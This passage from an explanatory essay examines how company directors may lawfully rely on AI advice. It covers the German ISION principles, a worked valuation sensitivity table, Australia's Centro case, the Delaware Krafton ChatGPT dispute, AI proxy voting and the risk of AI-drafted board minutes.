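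Suppose a packaging company's AI system recommends buying a smaller rival for €85 million, and the board is inclined to agree. This is mainly a business decision, whereas the ISION case concerned a legal question, and German law gives directors more freedom in business decisions. But the law firm Freshfields reports that German-language scholars argue for treating AI output much like expert advice under the ISION principles.

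The board first has to give its adviser all the relevant information. A human adviser who saw no customer contracts would probably ask for them, but an AI system may produce a confident valuation without them. The directors should therefore list the documents the system used and look for gaps. Strohn recommends that an expert's opinion state what information it was based on, because directors may later have to prove that they supplied enough information.

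The requirement of professional qualification is harder to apply to a machine. Strohn notes that a specialist in residential tenancies is the wrong lawyer for a difficult question of company law. Similarly, a system that summarises contracts well may be poor at forecasting a packaging company's sales. The board could ask how accurate the system's forecasts for earlier purchases were. The board would still need a lawyer's advice on whether the purchase is legal, because the ISION test requires a member of a profession.

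Advice from an AI system is not independent merely because the system has no career to protect. Strohn thinks a company's own legal department can be independent if the board asks it an open question, such as how the company could lawfully carry out a transaction. Its independence becomes doubtful if the board has already chosen a plan and wants legal cover for it. A chief executive who types "make the case for buying this company" is likewise seeking support for a plan already chosen. Strohn also says that whoever drew up a plan should not review it, since they will want to prove that their work was sound. If the AI system proposed the purchase, the board should get the review from someone else rather than from a second copy of the same model, which would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

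### A plausibility check without the full analysis

Strohn calls the plausibility check the most problematic condition. It is meant to stop directors from using an opinion merely as cover. They must read the opinion thoroughly and ask whether, as laypeople, they understand it and find it convincing. An opinion fails the check if it contradicts itself, is obviously superficial, or favours one interest over others without explaining why. If it runs to hundreds of pages, directors should ask for a summary.

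Langenbucher's earlier *KI in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands der Aktiengesellschaft* (2023) applies this to AI. She expects directors to look for places where the known weaknesses of AI could affect the answer, such as a recent market change missing from the data, and to make sure that the system gives much the same forecast when asked again. She does not expect them to inspect the code or repeat the data analysis.

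The packaging company's directors cannot reproduce the system's sales forecast, which it based on thousands of orders and market reports. But they can find out which assumptions the recommendation depends on. A standard way to value a business that grows at a steady rate is:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The system forecasts that the rival will produce €6 million in cash next year and grow by 3 per cent a year. The board requires a return of 9 per cent. The value is therefore €6 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.03), or €100 million, so €85 million looks cheap.

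One director has heard that the rival's largest customer, which provides a fifth of its cash flow, plans to make its own packaging. The board asks for the value with and without this customer, at different rates of growth:

| Yearly growth | Value with the customer | Value without the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | €100 million | €80 million |
| 2% | €86 million | €69 million |
| 1% | €75 million | €60 million |

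The purchase is worth its price only if the customer stays and growth is at least about 1.9 per cent. The directors can compare that figure with the rival's growth over the past ten years and call the customer. None of this requires them to know how the system arrived at 3 per cent.

If the directors buy because they have found good evidence of growth and the customer has signed a new contract, and they would have refused otherwise, their reasons meet both the causal and the endorsement standards. Whether those reasons meet the justification standard depends on how good the evidence is. A board that had already decided to buy could produce the same table afterwards, but it would be a post hoc rationalization.

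The check does not guarantee a genuine reason. The directors might take enough care to satisfy a court applying ISION and still buy the rival mainly because the chief executive wants to run a bigger company.

Directors could also simply defer to a system because it has an excellent record. That can be a genuine reason, as it can for a doctor, but the ISION test also requires directors to engage with the particular advice. This seems sensible for large acquisitions. A board makes few of them, so the system's record on similar deals will usually be short, and the directors may know things about the market that the system doesn't.

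Langenbucher warns that the board can end up only appearing to make the final decision. The more clearly the preparation points to one answer, the more the directors are just carrying out what the system proposed. The table makes this less likely because it shows them when they should refuse.

### Reading what they approve

Australian law is stricter about some documents. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), known as the Centro case, the directors of a property group had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The accounts also omitted large guarantees the group had given after the end of the financial year. Management and the outside auditors had missed the errors. Justice Middleton of the Federal Court still held that the directors had breached their duties, which required them to read the accounts, understand them and compare them with what they already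 knew about the company. They could take advice, but could not leave the whole task to their advisers.

The directors had received very large bundles of papers. Middleton replied that a board can control the information it receives and can take more time to read it. Many directors would now be tempted to ask an AI system for a summary. That could help them find the pages on debt, and a good system might have noticed the error. But a summary of wrong accounts could also repeat the error, and a director who read only the summary would not have read the accounts she approved. The court in *Tickner* objected to the minister's use of a summary for much the same reason.

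The Centro ruling does not require directors to redo the auditors' work. The Centro directors knew about the debts, and a careful reader with a basic knowledge of accounting could have seen that the figures were in the wrong place. Directors who use AI are likewise best placed to catch an error when the output conflicts with something they already know.

### What a chief executive asked ChatGPT

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had decided whether a board had failed to oversee the risks of AI. However, a Delaware judge had already ruled on a dispute in which a chief executive took advice from a chatbot.

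The South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million in 2021. According to *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton also promised the sellers $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to a total of $250 million. Each extra dollar of revenue between $69.8 million and about $150 million would therefore cost Krafton more than three dollars. The contract left the two founders and the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, in control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for specified kinds of serious misconduct.

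As the studio prepared a sequel that was likely to trigger the payment, Krafton's chief executive feared that he had agreed to a "pushover" contract. He asked a chatbot, which Fortune (2026) identifies as ChatGPT, to help him plan a takeover of the studio. Krafton then dismissed all three men, saying that the game was not ready. After the sellers' representative sued, Krafton dropped that reason. It instead accused all three of downloading company data and the founders of secretly semi-retiring.

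Judge Lori Will found that the new reasons were pretexts. Krafton had long known and accepted that the founders were doing less, and Gill and the founders had kept the data confidential and returned it. She reinstated Gill and extended the period for earning the payment by the length of time he had been out of his job. She left damages for a later stage.

The dispute was over a contract, so the business judgment rule did not protect Krafton. ChatGPT helped the chief executive with the method, but he already had his own reason for wanting control. As with the officials who cancelled the humanities grants, a person's genuine reason can be the one he least wants to state in a letter. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that what executives type into AI tools may not be protected by legal privilege and can become evidence against them.

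### Investors' votes

Shareholders may also use AI to judge what directors propose. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using outside firms' advice on how to vote at American companies' meetings, and would instead use an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ to help. Asset managers vote on behalf of savers at thousands of meetings, so even before AI few could study every proposal closely.

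A system like this can only use what the company discloses. Holders of 69.9 per cent of Trans Union's shares voted for the sale, but the vote did not protect the directors, because they had not told shareholders all the important facts. An AI system reading the same documents could not have revealed that Van Gorkom had proposed the price himself. It might have flagged the lack of a valuation, and a fund manager could then have asked for one before voting.

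### Better informed, or better documented

Even on that Saturday, an AI system with access to the company's accounts could have given Trans Union's board a rough valuation within minutes, summarised the agreement when it arrived, and suggested questions for Van Gorkom. Langenbucher argues that directors may sometimes have a duty to consult a system that the company already has, if it would clearly improve the decision, the data are good and mistakes would not be too damaging. For business decisions, she would impose this duty only if directors would otherwise be inadequately informed.

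Montagnani and Passador (2026) are more worried that relying on AI may weaken the justification for trusting boards. Courts defer to directors because they assume directors have exercised judgement, which is harder to assume if directors neither fully understand the systems they use nor meaningfully question them.

The usual advice is to keep better records. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025) tells German boards to check AI output for plausibility and to be able to show how they reached their decisions. KPMG Law recommends saving the prompts, the documents provided and the results, and warns that directors who cannot prove they had adequate information may lose the business judgment rule's protection.

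Saved prompts can be good evidence, as they were in the humanities grants case. Polished papers and minutes are weaker evidence now that AI can write them. The shareholders in *Van Gorkom* won largely because the file contained so little. If an equally rushed chief executive had an AI system write a 60-page valuation supporting $55, the file would look much better, even if no director opened the valuation. The system could then draft minutes from the agenda and the papers, recording that the board "discussed the valuation in detail and challenged the key assumptions". If the directors approved those minutes without correcting them, the company would have a record of a discussion that never took place.

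The accuracy of AI-drafted minutes depends on what the system works from. Minutes drafted from a recording of the meeting may be more accurate than a tired secretary's notes, but minutes drafted from the board papers describe only what was planned. A board that uses AI for its minutes should therefore record the source, and each director should check that she asked the questions attributed to her.

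Strohn advises directors to write down why they found an opinion plausible, partly to make them examine their own conduct and partly to help them defend it in court. A sentence such as "the board considered the advice carefully" would not help with either. An email sent before the vote, asking whether the largest customer had renewed its contract, would be much better evidence.

Courts can also question directors more freely than they can question officials or judges. Within four weeks of filing suit, the Trans Union shareholders' lawyers had taken sworn testimony from eight of the ten directors. A lawyer could ask the packaging company's directors what growth rate would have made them refuse the purchase. Those who had worked through the table could answer, and could explain how they checked whether growth would be that high.
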